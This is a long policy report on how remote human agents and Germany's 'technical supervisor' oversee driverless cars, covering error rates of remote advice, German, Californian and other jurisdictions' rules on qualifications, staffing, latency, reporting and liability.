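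Waymo has some evidence that the combination works. It told Markey that across 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas. The cars received remote advice throughout, so the total should already include any serious crashes caused by bad advice. This is a strong reason to doubt that agents' errors often hurt people. It is less reassuring about rare but especially dangerous mistakes, such as passing stopped school buses, because a fleet can make many of them before a child steps into a car's path.

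### Catching a wrong answer

One remedy is for the ADS to treat an agent's answer as evidence rather than as a decision. Suppose that, before asking, it puts the probability that a bus's signals are active at $p$. An agent wrongly answers "No" with probability $m$ when they are active, and wrongly answers "Yes" with probability $f$ when they are not. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the signals are active after the agent answers "No" is

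$$P(\text{active} \mid \text{No}) = \frac{p\,m}{p\,m + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

If agents are right 98% of the time in both situations, so that $m = f = 0.02$, the results are:

| ADS's estimate before asking | After one "No" | After two independent "No" answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 0.005% |
| 50% | 2% | 0.04% |
| 90% | 16% | 0.4% |

The 98% is invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact figure. If the ADS was already 90% sure that the signals were on, a "No" from a very good agent still leaves about a one in six chance that children are boarding. A car that drove on would be giving the agent's answer far too much weight. If the ADS was only 10% sure, the same answer would be enough to rely on for most purposes.

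A second agent would help most when the first one contradicts the car's perception of the scene. If one request in 20 needed a second opinion, the agents' workload would rise by about 5%, and both agents could look at the scene at the same time. The benefit shrinks if both make the same mistake, perhaps because the video is blurred or the question is misleading. In the 90% case, if the second agent repeated half of the first one's wrong "No" answers, the remaining risk would be about 9% instead of 0.4%. The second agent should therefore see the scene without knowing the first answer, preferably from another camera angle.

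Clearer wording could also reduce errors. "Is this a school bus with active signals?" combines two questions, so "No" could mean that the vehicle isn't a school bus or that its signals are off. Separate questions about what the vehicle is and what its lights are doing, with "can't tell" as an option, might be clearer. NTSB hasn't published the screen that the Austin agent used, so that screen may already have offered something like this.

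Waiting is often the simplest safeguard. A bus usually finishes loading within a minute or two, so a car loses little time by staying put until it detects the stop arms folding away. Waiting works badly if the bus has broken down with its lights on, or if the software has mistaken a parked van for a bus. The car would then need some way to proceed, and getting a second opinion after a couple of minutes would be safer than accepting the first answer immediately.

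A company could apply the same rule to red lights, railway crossings and officers directing traffic. Any agent could tell the car to stay stopped, but a single agent could not clear it to go when the car's sensors suggested otherwise. Agents' advice would then be more useful for preventing mistakes than for ending delays. The rule would also leave more cars waiting, which can be dangerous, as it was in San Francisco during the power cut. It therefore makes more sense when a car meets a school bus than when traffic lights are out across a city.

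It makes sense for an agent to keep watching after telling a car to disregard an obstacle, but this would have been less useful in Austin. (Cruise's remote centre didn't continuously oversee its cars' driving either, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).) An agent who watched the Austin car start to move might have noticed the stop arms, but would have needed a quick way to stop the car and would have had only a few seconds to use it. Looking more carefully before answering would probably be more reliable.

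These precautions all take more of the agents' time, which companies want to reduce. Koopman (2025), in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, warns that cutting human involvement too far, or in the wrong way, could put a company out of business after a high-profile crash. A company can keep the extra time small by getting second opinions only on the few questions where a wrong answer could kill someone. To choose those questions well, it would have to record every wrong answer, including those that caused no crash.

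## What does German law require of a technical supervisor?

German law determines who may advise a driverless car, whereas American companies largely decide this for themselves. In Germany, every autonomous vehicle in regular service on public roads needs a technical supervisor (Technische Aufsicht), a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle during operation and approve manoeuvres for it.

The rules are in the Road Traffic Act, or *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 1909), to which parliament added sections 1d to 1l in 2021, and in an ordinance that fills in the details. The ordinance, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung*, or AFGBV (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2022), took effect on 1 July 2022. Parliament last amended both texts in May 2026.

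The federal government created the role of technical supervisor so that a person could stop a Level 4 vehicle, which has no driver, according to its bill for the 2021 amendment, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2021). The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic of 1968 relies on a driver to stop the vehicle if necessary. In 2018 a United Nations forum on road safety accepted Level 4 vehicles as compatible with the convention if, among other things, a person could deactivate them. That person could be outside the vehicle and at any distance.

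### Three approvals

A driverless vehicle needs three approvals before it can enter regular service. The keeper (Halter) is the person or company that runs the vehicle, normally the fleet operator.

| Approval | Who applies | Who decides | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Manufacturer | Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) | Whether the vehicle meets the technical requirements |
| Operating area | Keeper | Usually an authority under state law | Whether the roads, staff and control room are suitable |
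| Registration | Keeper | Registration office | Number plates, insurance and the limit to the approved area |

The 2021 bill provided only for a national vehicle permit. The Act now also accepts a type approval under European Union rules, which should help a manufacturer that wants to sell the same vehicle in several countries. The ordinance has not been fully updated to match, and its rules on operating areas and registration still refer to the national permit or an equivalent approval from another member state, not to the EU type approval.

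The states have a large role because they had to consent to the ordinance. The transport ministry sent its draft, Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Verordnung zur Regelung des Betriebs von Kraftfahrzeugen mit automatisierter und autonomer Fahrfunktion* (2022), to the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments. The Bundesrat's committees asked in their *Empfehlungen der Ausschüsse* (2022) to remove wording that would have let federal road authorities approve operating areas. In the current text, authorities responsible under state law approve most operating areas, and a federal company approves those on motorways and other roads under federal administration.

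The technical supervisor first becomes relevant at the second approval. The keeper must prove that someone can deactivate the vehicle and release manoeuvres throughout the area "at any time". The keeper must also submit the supervisor's certificate of good conduct and driving records, and report later staff changes immediately. Reporting changes is easy for a shuttle service with five supervisors, but a control centre with 300 staff, a fifth of whom left each year, would have to report about 60 replacements a year to every authority that had approved one of its areas.

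### Following one blocked lane through the law

The government's bill gives the example of an obstacle standing in one lane of a two-lane road with a solid centre line. Human drivers check for oncoming traffic and go round it. An autonomous vehicle may not decide to do this by itself, because crossing the line would break a traffic rule.

The Road Traffic Act requires the vehicle to put itself into a minimal risk condition by stopping in the safest place possible and switching on its hazard lights. This is stricter than SAE International's definition, which accepts any stop in the lane. But if the vehicle is boxed in behind an obstacle, the safest place it can reach may still be the lane.

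The vehicle then proposes one or more manoeuvres for continuing and sends the supervisor data about them. The supervisor must assess the proposals, and must approve a manoeuvre if the data are good enough and it would not endanger traffic. The vehicle does the steering and braking itself.

The bill would have required the supervisor to approve a manoeuvre as soon as the vehicle displayed it and the data allowed an assessment. Read literally, this could have obliged a supervisor to approve an unsafe manoeuvre. Parliament corrected this in the final version by adding a duty to assess the manoeuvre and a condition that it be safe.

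The supervisor can also specify a manoeuvre when something else prevents the vehicle from handling a situation on its own. The German government gives the examples of a traffic light stuck on red and a car that has stopped on the hard shoulder but could drive slowly to the next lay-by to let its passengers out. It excludes brief problems that arise while driving, which the vehicle must always handle itself.

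If the supervisor specifies a manoeuvre that would endanger anyone, the vehicle must refuse it and enter a minimal risk condition. American companies told Senator Markey that their vehicles do the same, but German law makes this a condition of approval. Like the American checks, this requirement protects only against dangers that the vehicle recognises.

It is unclear how German law would treat the question in the Austin school bus case. The Act covers releasing a manoeuvre, specifying one and deactivating the vehicle, but doesn't mention answering a factual question, such as whether a bus has its signals on. A court might treat the answer as the release of a manoeuvre if the car drove on because of it. A company could argue that the answer was only information, but the first reading makes more sense because the answer has the same effect on the road as a release.

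### Ending the stop

If a blocked lane has put a vehicle into a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must also investigate what caused the condition, and whether it was necessary, before ending it under section 14 of the ordinance. The supervisor must document the result. A vehicle without conventional controls can't leave this condition on its own.

This might take only a few clicks if the cause is a parked lorry and the software fills in the report. But if each investigation takes a minute or two, a fleet could need far more staff. In the earlier example of 100 vehicles and five agents, sessions of two minutes instead of 30 seconds would keep an average of 12 agents busy, so the fleet would need at least 13.

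The rules are stricter after a defect. The vehicle may come to a stop using an emergency driving function, which works only at walking pace with the hazard lights on. Someone must then drive it manually until a lasting repair is complete.

If the stopped vehicle endangers or obstructs traffic, the operator must remove it from the road immediately, and the supervisor investigates afterwards using the stored data. Without this exception, an ambulance might have to wait behind the vehicle while the supervisor finished a report.

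### The supervisor's duties and the radio link

Section 1f(2) of the Act lists four duties.

| What happens | What the supervisor must do |
|---|---|
| The vehicle indicates an alternative manoeuvre | Assess it and release the vehicle for it if it is safe |
| The vehicle signals that it needs deactivation | Deactivate the autonomous driving function immediately |
| The vehicle reports on its own condition | Assess the report and start any necessary safety measures |
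| The vehicle enters a minimal risk condition | Contact the occupants immediately and start the necessary safety measures |

When deactivated, the vehicle must bring itself to a minimal risk condition. Passengers can also deactivate it, an option parliament added to the bill.

The Bundesregierung interprets the fourth duty broadly. It expects the supervisor to tell passengers what has happened and what they should do, keep the vehicle from becoming an obstacle, and make an emergency call if needed. A supervisor who left passengers without an explanation for half an hour, as happened to Lu Guanggu in Wuhan, would probably be breaking German law unless there was a good reason for the delay.

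Section 1e(2) also requires radio links that are stable enough and protected against unauthorised interference, especially the link to the supervisor. If a link breaks or an intruder gains access to it, the vehicle must put itself into a minimal risk condition. The government wanted each vehicle to have a backup connection in case it loses one. It also wrote that the vehicle should stop at the next possible place and shouldn't normally make an emergency stop.

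These provisions set no maximum latency. They require the vehicle to alert the supervisor with "sufficient" time in reserve but do not specify a number of seconds. This flexibility is reasonable for a stationary car, but it leaves the KBA and the local authority to decide what is sufficient, and two authorities could reach different answers.

The vehicle's keeper must record latency and bandwidth whenever the supervisor intervenes or there is an accident, near miss, unplanned lane change or disruption. The record also includes the number and times of released manoeuvres and every command sent to the vehicle from outside. The Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) can demand these data, along with the supervisor's name and proof of qualifications, when it needs them to monitor safe operation.

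The German regulator can therefore obtain much of the information that the American companies withheld from Markey. The government wanted the number of released manoeuvres recorded so that authorities could notice when releases became frequent and judge how well the vehicle was performing. Public access is more limited, though the KBA may give universities and other research bodies data that don't identify anyone. Injured people can also ask the keeper for the data they need to pursue a claim.

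### Why the supervisor isn't a driver

Under an existing rule in German law, a person in the driver's seat who activates an automated driving function and uses it to control the vehicle still counts as the driver, even with their hands off the wheel. The Act contains no similar rule for the technical supervisor.

A driver using an automated function may look away from the road but must be ready to take over. An autonomous vehicle, by contrast, must manage the entire driving task in its operating area without a driver's intervention or constant monitoring by the supervisor. The German federal government describes the supervisor's task as a check on what is evident (Evidenzkontrolle), in which the supervisor reacts when the vehicle signals a need. Waymo describes its agents similarly.

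The ordinance regulates manual driving separately from technical supervision. A person may drive an autonomous vehicle from outside only at walking pace and from no more than 6 metres away, and the manufacturer must enforce that distance by technical means. At higher speeds, the driver has to sit in the vehicle. A supervisor in a distant control room can therefore choose among manoeuvres but can't steer the vehicle.

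German law doesn't require a technical supervisor to watch the vehicles, so the title is slightly misleading. Germany relies on the vehicle approval to identify vehicles that drive badly without requesting help, as Waymo's did in closed freeway lanes.

### Who pays when something goes wrong?

Someone injured by an autonomous vehicle can normally claim compensation from its keeper, who is liable under German law even when not at fault. The keeper needs liability insurance before registering the vehicle.

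Keepers of vehicles that can't exceed 20 km/h are normally exempt from no-fault liability. A slow autonomous shuttle would therefore have had no liable driver or keeper, so the 2021 amendment removed the exemption for autonomous vehicles. It also extended the higher compensation limits for automated driving to autonomous vehicles.

The supervisor isn't liable as a driver but can still be liable for a culpable breach of duty that causes damage, for example by releasing an obviously dangerous manoeuvre. The keeper's insurance must also cover the supervisor. The German government expected the keeper normally to answer for the supervisor's fault too, because its draft required the keeper to perform the supervisor's tasks. Parliament changed this to a duty to ensure that someone performs them. This change might matter in a dispute between the keeper and the supervisor, but it should make little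 difference to an injured pedestrian, who can rely on the keeper's no-fault liability.

Koopman's worry that nobody will be responsible after a remote agent gives bad advice therefore applies less in Germany. The pedestrian doesn't first have to prove whether the agent or the software made the mistake. That question would still matter to the keeper's insurer, which might try to recover its costs from the manufacturer.

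### Who may do the job?

Section 14 of the ordinance sets four requirements for the supervisor:

- a degree, or a state-certified technician qualification, in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering or in aircraft technology
- training from the manufacturer on the vehicle in question
- a valid driving licence for the vehicle's class
- proven reliability, which a person with more than three penalty points doesn't have

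The list of subjects is rather odd, because an aircraft engineer qualifies but someone with only a computer science degree doesn't, even though the vehicle depends on software. A university degree isn't required, since a technician qualification also counts.

With the keeper's consent, the supervisor may also use helpers, who don't need an engineering qualification.

| | Supervisor | Helper |
|---|---|---|
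| Engineering qualification | Required | Not required |
| Work experience | No minimum | Three years in transport or the motor trade |
| Manufacturer training | Required, with no stated interval for repeating it | At least once a year |
| Practical test | Not specified | Required, including simulated faults |
| Driving licence for the vehicle's class | Always required | Required for driving manually or releasing manoeuvres |

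A helper with the right licence may release manoeuvres, so a German control room could have one engineer and a larger group of experienced transport workers who answer most requests. The duties still belong to the supervisor, who uses the helpers to fulfil them.

The rules for helpers suit the work better in some ways, because someone who has to handle simulated faults every year has shown competence more recently than an engineer who completed one course. But the ordinance doesn't require the test to include scenes in which the vehicle's proposed plan is wrong. Such scenes would show whether a helper approves plans too readily.

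Neither the Act's definition nor section 14 requires the supervisor to be in Germany. The UN forum's reasoning also allows deactivation from any distance. An overseas centre would still need staff with the required qualifications, licences and records, so a German fleet could not simply adopt Waymo's requirements for its agents in the Philippines.

### No fixed number of vehicles per supervisor

Neither the Act's sections on autonomous vehicles nor the ordinance's rules for keepers and supervisors set a staffing ratio. The German federal government expressly left room for one supervisor to look after several vehicles, provided the supervisor could still fulfil the duties in each case. Waymo's ratio of roughly 43 vehicles per agent would not be illegal in itself.

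The supervisor's duties limit how many vehicles one person can oversee. An operator has to show that someone can release manoeuvres at any time, and the supervisor must contact passengers immediately after a stop. If 100 vehicles stopped at once, one supervisor spending two minutes on each vehicle's passengers would need more than three hours to reach them all. The authority that approves the operating area can attach conditions, so it could presumably require a minimum number of staff.

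This approach seems better than one national ratio, since no single number suits every fleet. But it works only if the authority checks how many vehicles might request help at the same time, how long they would wait, and when the operator would withdraw them from service.

Even a fleet with only one supervisor on duty at a time would need four or five engineers or technicians to staff that position around the clock.

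### Bitkom's objections

In *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), Bitkom, an association of more than 2,300 digital companies, called the ordinance a milestone but asked for changes to the rules, complaining that Germany was struggling to move from testing to regular service. Its members would benefit from cheaper and simpler rules, but several of its objections concern real problems.

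Bitkom argues that a general engineering degree is poor evidence that someone can work safely with a particular ADS, and that requiring one excludes capable people without measurably improving safety. This is convincing for the ordinary work of deciding whether a car may cross a solid line, which a former bus driver may well judge better than an electrical engineer.

Bitkom's argument is weaker for the rest of the job, because a supervisor also has to assess fault signals and work out why a vehicle stopped, and technical training helps with both. The 2021 bill does not explain the degree requirement because it left qualifications to the later ordinance, but these duties are the most plausible reason for it. Bitkom also gives too little weight to the rule that already lets helpers release manoeuvres without a degree.

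Its proposed solution is to divide the role by task, using SAE International's terms and AVSC's best practice. Staff who interact with vehicles would then need different qualifications from those who talk to people. This seems sensible, provided an engineer remains available when a vehicle reports a fault.

The second objection is to the requirement that the technical supervisor be a natural person. Bitkom wants a company to be able to hold the role, with employees carrying out different duties on its behalf, as under the British plan for a licensed operator. It says that tying the role to one individual makes large fleets inefficient. Identifying one supervisor for each vehicle at every moment would be awkward in a pool like Waymo's, where any available agent may help any car.

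The German government chose to make the technical supervisor a natural person because it feared that an institution's internal organisation could get in the way of the supervisor's duties. That concern is reasonable, because a company can divide a task among so many departments that nobody feels responsible for it. But a named engineer may have no power over the budget, the software or the number of colleagues on duty. If a company cuts its night shift too far, it makes little sense to place legal responsibility mainly on the person left in the control room.

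A combination might work better, in which the company holds the legal role, answers for staffing and equipment, and names a qualified person for each shift who has the authority to stop the fleet. Bitkom separately proposes that the fleet operator carry the main responsibility for day-to-day operation, which would fit this arrangement.

The third objection is to the phrase "at any time" (zu jeder Zeit). A vehicle may briefly lose its connection when it switches between mobile networks, and no network can fully prevent this. Bitkom worries that an authority could treat such a gap as a breach. The authority must revoke its approval of the area if the operator can no longer guarantee deactivation and the release of manoeuvres.

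Bitkom wants the law to treat the condition as met if the system performs continuously and has suitable backups. The government called for redundant links, which suggests that it didn't expect any single connection to be perfect. But "suitable backups" is almost as vague as "at any time", and a time limit would be clearer. While the connection is down, the supervisor can't deactivate the car, which at 50 km/h travels 28 metres in two seconds and 278 metres in 20 seconds.

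Bitkom also wants clearer rules for contact between emergency crews and the vehicle or its supervisor, and suggests California's protocol as a model. The ordinance already requires technical measures that let emergency crews immobilise an autonomous vehicle after an accident. The ordinance doesn't set a maximum waiting time for calls to the control room, although an overloaded hotline was one of the problems during the San Francisco power cut.

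The ordinance requires a stopped vehicle to be removed immediately only if the stop endangers or obstructs traffic, so a properly parked vehicle should normally be unaffected. Bitkom is therefore less persuasive when it argues that a safely parked vehicle, like an ordinary broken-down car, needn't leave the road immediately.

### What changed in 2026, and what still happens in testing

The amendment of May 2026, passed three months after Bitkom's paper, did not resolve the paper's three main objections. The supervisor must still be a natural person with an engineering qualification, and "at any time" is still undefined.

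The current text does include one change that Bitkom welcomed as a proposal. The KBA can now grant test vehicles exceptions from several sets of rules, so developers don't have to apply to different authorities. These exceptions can cover the qualifications in section 14, but not the requirement for someone to monitor an autonomous test vehicle on the spot, because the KBA may not waive the provisions that contain it.

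Unlike regular driverless service, testing an autonomous function therefore requires a technical supervisor who is physically present and constantly monitors the vehicle. Someone on site must also be able to override the system; the German federal government specifically ruled out relying on a remote override during testing. Tests of less advanced automated functions need a driver instead of a technical supervisor.

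Volkswagen's mobility company MOIA, for example, was testing self-driving ID. Buzz vans in Hamburg in 2025 with safety drivers on board. Control centre staff can practise talking to passengers and answering requests on these trips, but legally the trips still depend on the safety driver. The tests can't fully show how passengers behave when they are alone, or whether remote staff cope when nobody on board can correct a mistake.

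Bitkom makes the same point about passengers and wants driverless testing in two stages. In the first, companies could test with no one on board after the KBA had approved the vehicle but before the local authority had approved the area. In the second, they could run driverless tests under a test permit with a limited group of users. The first stage is easier to justify because the vehicle would already have technical approval. The second would need stricter limits on speed and place because it would put people near a driverless vehicle without that approval.

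Bitkom also says that authorities usually restrict test passengers to people who have registered in advance. These volunteers may be more patient and better with technology than the general public. A supervisor who has dealt only with them has had little practice with passengers who are frightened or drunk.

The Act requires the transport ministry to evaluate the 2021 rules after the end of 2023 and, if necessary, again by 2030. The records of released manoeuvres would be especially useful for this because they could show whether vehicles need a supervisor less often as they improve, and whether engineers and helpers make different decisions in similar situations.

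### Remote driving has its own ordinance

Germany regulates remote driving separately, under an ordinance that took effect on 1 December 2025 for a five-year trial period. The ordinance lets a person outside a vehicle drive it on public roads using a control station and equipment in the vehicle, as Vay's remote drivers do in Las Vegas.

The ordinance treats remote driving as driving under the Road Traffic Act. The person at the control station is therefore the driver, unlike a technical supervisor. The ordinance leaves the Act's rules on automated and autonomous vehicles unchanged, so an operator can't avoid the requirements for a technical supervisor by calling that person a remote driver.

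The two sets of rules would separate some functions that American companies handle in the same control room. Tesla's direct remote driving, at up to 10 mph, would be too fast and too far from the vehicle for the AFGBV's manual mode, so Tesla would presumably also need permission under the remote-driving ordinance.

Waymo's tool for moving a car off a fast road is harder to classify. It moves the car at 2 mph, which is within walking pace, but the agent may be hundreds of miles away. If the agent controls the movement directly, the AFGBV's distance limit would rule the tool out. If the agent only specifies a short manoeuvre, which the vehicle itself checks and carries out, the tool could count as technical supervision.

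## How do other jurisdictions regulate remote staff?

California, like Germany, has separate rules for remote driving and remote advice. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits to driverless fleets, rewrote its regulations on 28 April 2026. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation (2026) called this the most significant update since the state first permitted driverless testing in 2018. A 2024 law, AB 1777, has governed how fleets deal with emergency services since 1 July 2026. Another law, SB 1246, will add duties in July 2028.

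The United States has no national equivalent. NHTSA regulates vehicle safety, and it set conditions for Zoox's remote staff because the company needed an exemption from vehicle standards.

Other governments have taken different approaches. The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 covers vehicle approval, so it describes what a remote person may do to a vehicle and leaves member states to regulate how services run. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for licensing companies that oversee journeys with nobody in charge on board. Since April 2023, Japan has required the holder of a driverless permit to appoint a supervisor. China's transport ministry issued national guidelines for driverless transport services in December 2023.

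### Who may do the job?

California requires much more of people who drive remotely than of people who advise. California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* sets out the requirements, and the DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* extends them to fleets that have moved beyond testing.

| | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves the person? | The DMV, with an individual permit | The company |
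| Driving licence | Held for at least three years | Valid |
| Driving record | No more than one violation point, no at-fault injury crash, no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years | No requirement |
| Training | Certified for each task | Certified for each type of request |
| Fatigue | The company must assess and reduce the risk | No requirement |
| Extra rules for heavy trucks | Commercial licence standards, limits on hours, drug and alcohol tests | None of these |

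(The remote-driver rules are in section 227.38. California Code of Regulations' *Manufacturer's Permit to Test Autonomous Vehicles That Do Not Require a Driver* shows that this number used to belong to the driverless testing permit, so older references to it concern something else.)

Lighter rules for assistants make sense because the ADS keeps driving while they work. The gap on fatigue is harder to justify, because a tired assistant can also misread a scene. Neither the limit on hours nor the fatigue assessment would cover a truck assistant on a 12-hour night shift like Aurora's.

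The assistant's licence can apparently come from any country. The DMV requires only that it be valid and that the company record which jurisdiction issued it, so Waymo's agents in the Philippines could qualify.

Every assistant must also be able to immobilise the vehicle or bring it to a controlled stop in its path. An assistant who noticed a mistake as the vehicle moved off could then stop it, although the rules do not require the assistant to keep watching.

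California regulates the quality of the advice that remote assistants give when an emergency forces a driverless truck off its planned route. The assistant must follow the directions of first responders, and may not choose the detour using only an ordinary mapping service such as Google Maps, because such services don't show which roads are legal for heavy trucks.

The EU regulation defines what a "remote intervention operator" may do but sets no personal qualifications for the role. The operator may confirm a manoeuvre that a stationary vehicle proposes. After a minimal risk stop, the operator may also request that the vehicle move to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h, but may not drive it.

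Japan doesn't require its supervisors to hold a driving licence, whereas Germany requires both a licence and an engineering qualification. The British Act applies its main test to the company, which must be of good repute, financially sound and capable of doing the job safely. It leaves the details to secondary rules. In 2025 the government planned to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027.

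### Where may they work?

SB 1246 began as a much stricter bill than the one that passed. State senator Dave Cortese authored it, and SEIU California, a labour union, sponsored it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) analyses the March 2026 version, and CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026) carries the official digest of the law as enacted on 30 September.

| | March 2026 bill | Law from July 2028 |
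|---|---|---|
| Remote assistants | In the US, with a California licence | No location rule |
| Remote drivers | In the US, with a California licence | In the US, with a licence valid in California |
| Staffing | At least one remote worker for every three passenger vehicles | Communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous sessions |
| Help at the scene | Within 10 minutes | Immediate dispatch, with the DMV to set guidelines on arrival times |
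| Moving the vehicle | An emergency steering wheel | For vehicles without manual controls, remote staff must be able to shift them into neutral, move them as directed or turn them off |

The March bill would have ended Waymo's use of agents in the Philippines and also kept staff in other US states from assisting cars in California. States normally issue driving licences only to their own residents, so the requirement for a California licence would in practice have forced agents to live there. Waymo's agents in Michigan and Arizona could not have assisted cars in San Francisco, and Motional and May Mobility could not have served California from their centres in Las Vegas and Ann Arbor.

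According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, Cortese and the union argued that the rule would reduce concerns about latency and ensure that staff knew California's traffic laws. Neither goal requires a California licence, because the delay from Arizona is small and a test on California law would check an agent's knowledge more directly. *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*, from the free-market think tank Reason Foundation, called the requirement arbitrary and said that states across the country had rejected such restrictions. It also objected that the bill treated remote drivers and assistants alike, although their tasks are very different.

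The final law keeps the location rule only for remote drivers. Waymo says its agents abroad only give advice, so it can apparently keep using them.

The boundary between advising and driving now matters more, because an agent in Manila would be working illegally on Californian cars if a court decided that the agent was driving. The DMV's definition of the driving task includes recognising and classifying objects, and a remote driver is someone who performs "part or all" of that task in real time. This gives some support to Koopman's view that an agent who tells a car the colour of a light is doing part of the driving.

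However, the DMV separately defines a remote assistant as someone who provides "information or advice" when a vehicle can't manage a situation. Answering a question about a traffic light fits that definition better. Waymo's cars also send requests when they could proceed confidently without help, and the definition fits those less well.

Senator Markey's office (2026) announced on 31 March that he would soon introduce a federal bill with standards on location, latency, qualifications and reporting. The bill would presumably cover assistants as well as drivers, since his inquiry was about assistants.

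### How quickly must they answer?

California sets a deadline for remote staff to answer calls from people, but not requests for help from vehicles. AB 1777 requires driverless fleets to have a telephone line for emergency officials and a two-way voice device in each vehicle. To get a driverless testing permit, a company must also certify that staff who know the vehicle's situation will answer either one within 30 seconds. During the San Francisco power cut, one dispatcher was on hold with Waymo for 53 minutes.

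If an emergency official tells a company to keep its cars out of an area, the company has two minutes to pass the instruction to its fleet. In a large emergency, this rule could be more useful than a faster hotline because one message covers every car in the area.

The DMV sets a 30-second limit for answering a police officer's call about a robotaxi, but no limit for answering a request from the vehicle. A robotaxi in a junction could legally wait ten minutes for an agent to confirm that it may cross. A company short of staff would therefore have good reason to answer the officer first.

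California now requires a safety case for testing and deployment permits, and the company must describe its response times in it. The company must also give the average and maximum latency of the communications link and explain how it tested that its operations can cope with that latency. This is considerably more information than Markey obtained, but the DMV sets no maximum for response time or latency.

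Markey proposed a maximum latency, but the limit would be difficult to choose. A one-way limit of 200 ms would exclude Waymo's overseas centres, whose median is 250 ms, and Motional, which works only from Las Vegas but reported 300 ms from vehicle to agent. If the limit applied to the worst case, May Mobility would fail because its worst case is 500 ms, although its usual latency is among the lowest. Neither limit would identify the company whose agents take longest to answer.

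Japan regulates the connection more directly. A remote supervisor must check that the monitoring equipment is working and end the driverless operation if it isn't. This duty is clear when a link fails, but it doesn't cover cases where the link works and the supervisor is busy.

Cortese's bill also tried to set a deadline for in-person help. Industry opponents argued that nobody could guarantee a technician within 10 minutes everywhere. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the opponents cited a stretch of Interstate 40 with about 63 miles between two exits and an average commute of nearly 32 minutes in Los Angeles. The highway example is convincing, but the commute is a poor comparison because a company could station technicians around the city. The final law gives the DMV until 1 July 2028 to publish reasonable response times, which could differ between a city street and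 a desert road.

### How many are needed?

China's 2023 guidelines let a driverless taxi service use remote safety staff in designated areas if the city government consents and there is at least one staff member for every three vehicles. Cortese's March bill contained the same ratio.

Requiring one remote worker for every three cars would have greatly increased Waymo's costs. A fleet of 3,000 cars would need 1,000 workers on duty instead of about 70, and more than 4,000 on the payroll. At $18 an hour, remote staffing would cost $144 per car per day instead of about $10. The human driver in *Robotaxi Economics* earned as much in an eight-hour day, so most of the saving from removing the driver would disappear for a car that worked only one shift.

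On an ordinary day, most of these agents would have nothing to do. If cars need help 3% of the time, each agent would be busy for about five minutes an hour. Boredom makes people less attentive, so the extra staff might not improve the answers.

The ratio looks much better on a bad day. In the hypothetical power cut described earlier, 35 agents served 500 cars, and about 360 cars were stopped at any moment. One agent for every three cars would mean 167 agents, with about 100 busy. Cars would rarely queue, and only about 100 would be stopped, each for its half-minute session. A company that staffs for the average day can't match this, and a fixed ratio doesn't depend on predicting the surge correctly.

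But more remote staff can't help if the vehicles lose contact with them. In Wuhan, for example, the robotaxis had most likely lost their connection to Baidu's servers.

The ratio would also require a company whose cars needed help a tenth as often to employ just as many people, so the company would lose one of its reasons to improve its cars. A small fleet needs more agents per car than a large one, so a ratio strict enough for 30 cars would require more agents than necessary for 3,000.

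California ended up with two weaker requirements. The DMV's rules require a company to describe how it decides how many agents to have available at a given time. From July 2028, SB 1246 will also require enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions. "Communications capacity" could include staff, or it could mean only network connections and software. Under the narrower reading, a company that can carry 800 video feeds at once might comply with only 70 people to watch them.

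Neither the EU regulation nor the British Act sets a ratio. Japan's permit system doesn't fix one nationally either.

### What must companies report?

California's testing rules require monthly reports of every "vehicle immobilization", a stop in an active traffic lane from which a driverless vehicle can't continue and has to be retrieved or driven away by a person. The company must state:

- where the vehicle stopped and for how long
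- whether remote assistance tried to move it, and what finally did
- whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, interfered with an emergency or stopped on rail tracks
- whether other vehicles from the same company were stuck within 50 metres

The last item is a good one, since it would reveal the clusters that a report on each car alone would miss.

However, the definition leaves out cars that wait a long time for an agent and then drive on. About 96% of the long stops that Waymo counted during the December power cut ended with the car driving away. On a strict reading, those stops wouldn't be immobilisations, even though they included the waits for confirmation that caused much of the trouble.

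The reporting form lists a command from a remote assistant as one way the vehicle could have left the lane, although the definition doesn't include that outcome. This option suggests that the DMV thinks an assistant can order a vehicle to move without becoming its driver, which would help Waymo if it ever uses its 2 mph tool in California.

None of the regular reports in the testing rules includes the number of remote sessions. The March version of SB 1246 would have made the state publish monthly counts of incidents in which remote staff exercised control, but a company could have reported almost none by arguing that advice isn't control. The final law requires companies to give the DMV quarterly data on crashes, obstructions, immobilisations and technicians' response times, and the DMV will publish summaries.

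Much of the other information may not become public. Companies can redact trade secrets from their applications, including from the safety case, as long as they justify each redaction. The latency figures could easily count as trade secrets.

NHTSA's standing order requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. California copied the June 2025 version into its testing rules and will keep applying it even if NHTSA withdraws the order. But crash reporting doesn't cover a wrong answer from remote staff that leads to no crash, as happened in Austin.

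The AV Safety Data Act, which Senator Markey introduced in January 2026, would go somewhat further. Markey's office (2026) says it would require NHTSA to collect data on miles travelled, unplanned stoppages, and injuries involving drivers, pedestrians and cyclists. Researchers could then calculate each fleet's stoppage rate, but not how often remote staff help. Zoox's exemption was stricter on this point because it required the company to submit monthly reports of every unplanned piece of guidance.

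### Who answers for a mistake?

Under California's rules, the manufacturer is responsible for a driverless car's traffic offences. Since July 2026, a police officer who sees an offence can issue a notice of noncompliance, which the manufacturer must forward to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 hours if the officer marks it as urgent. If a remote agent's wrong answer led a car to pass a stopped school bus, the notice would go to the manufacturer, wherever the agent was.

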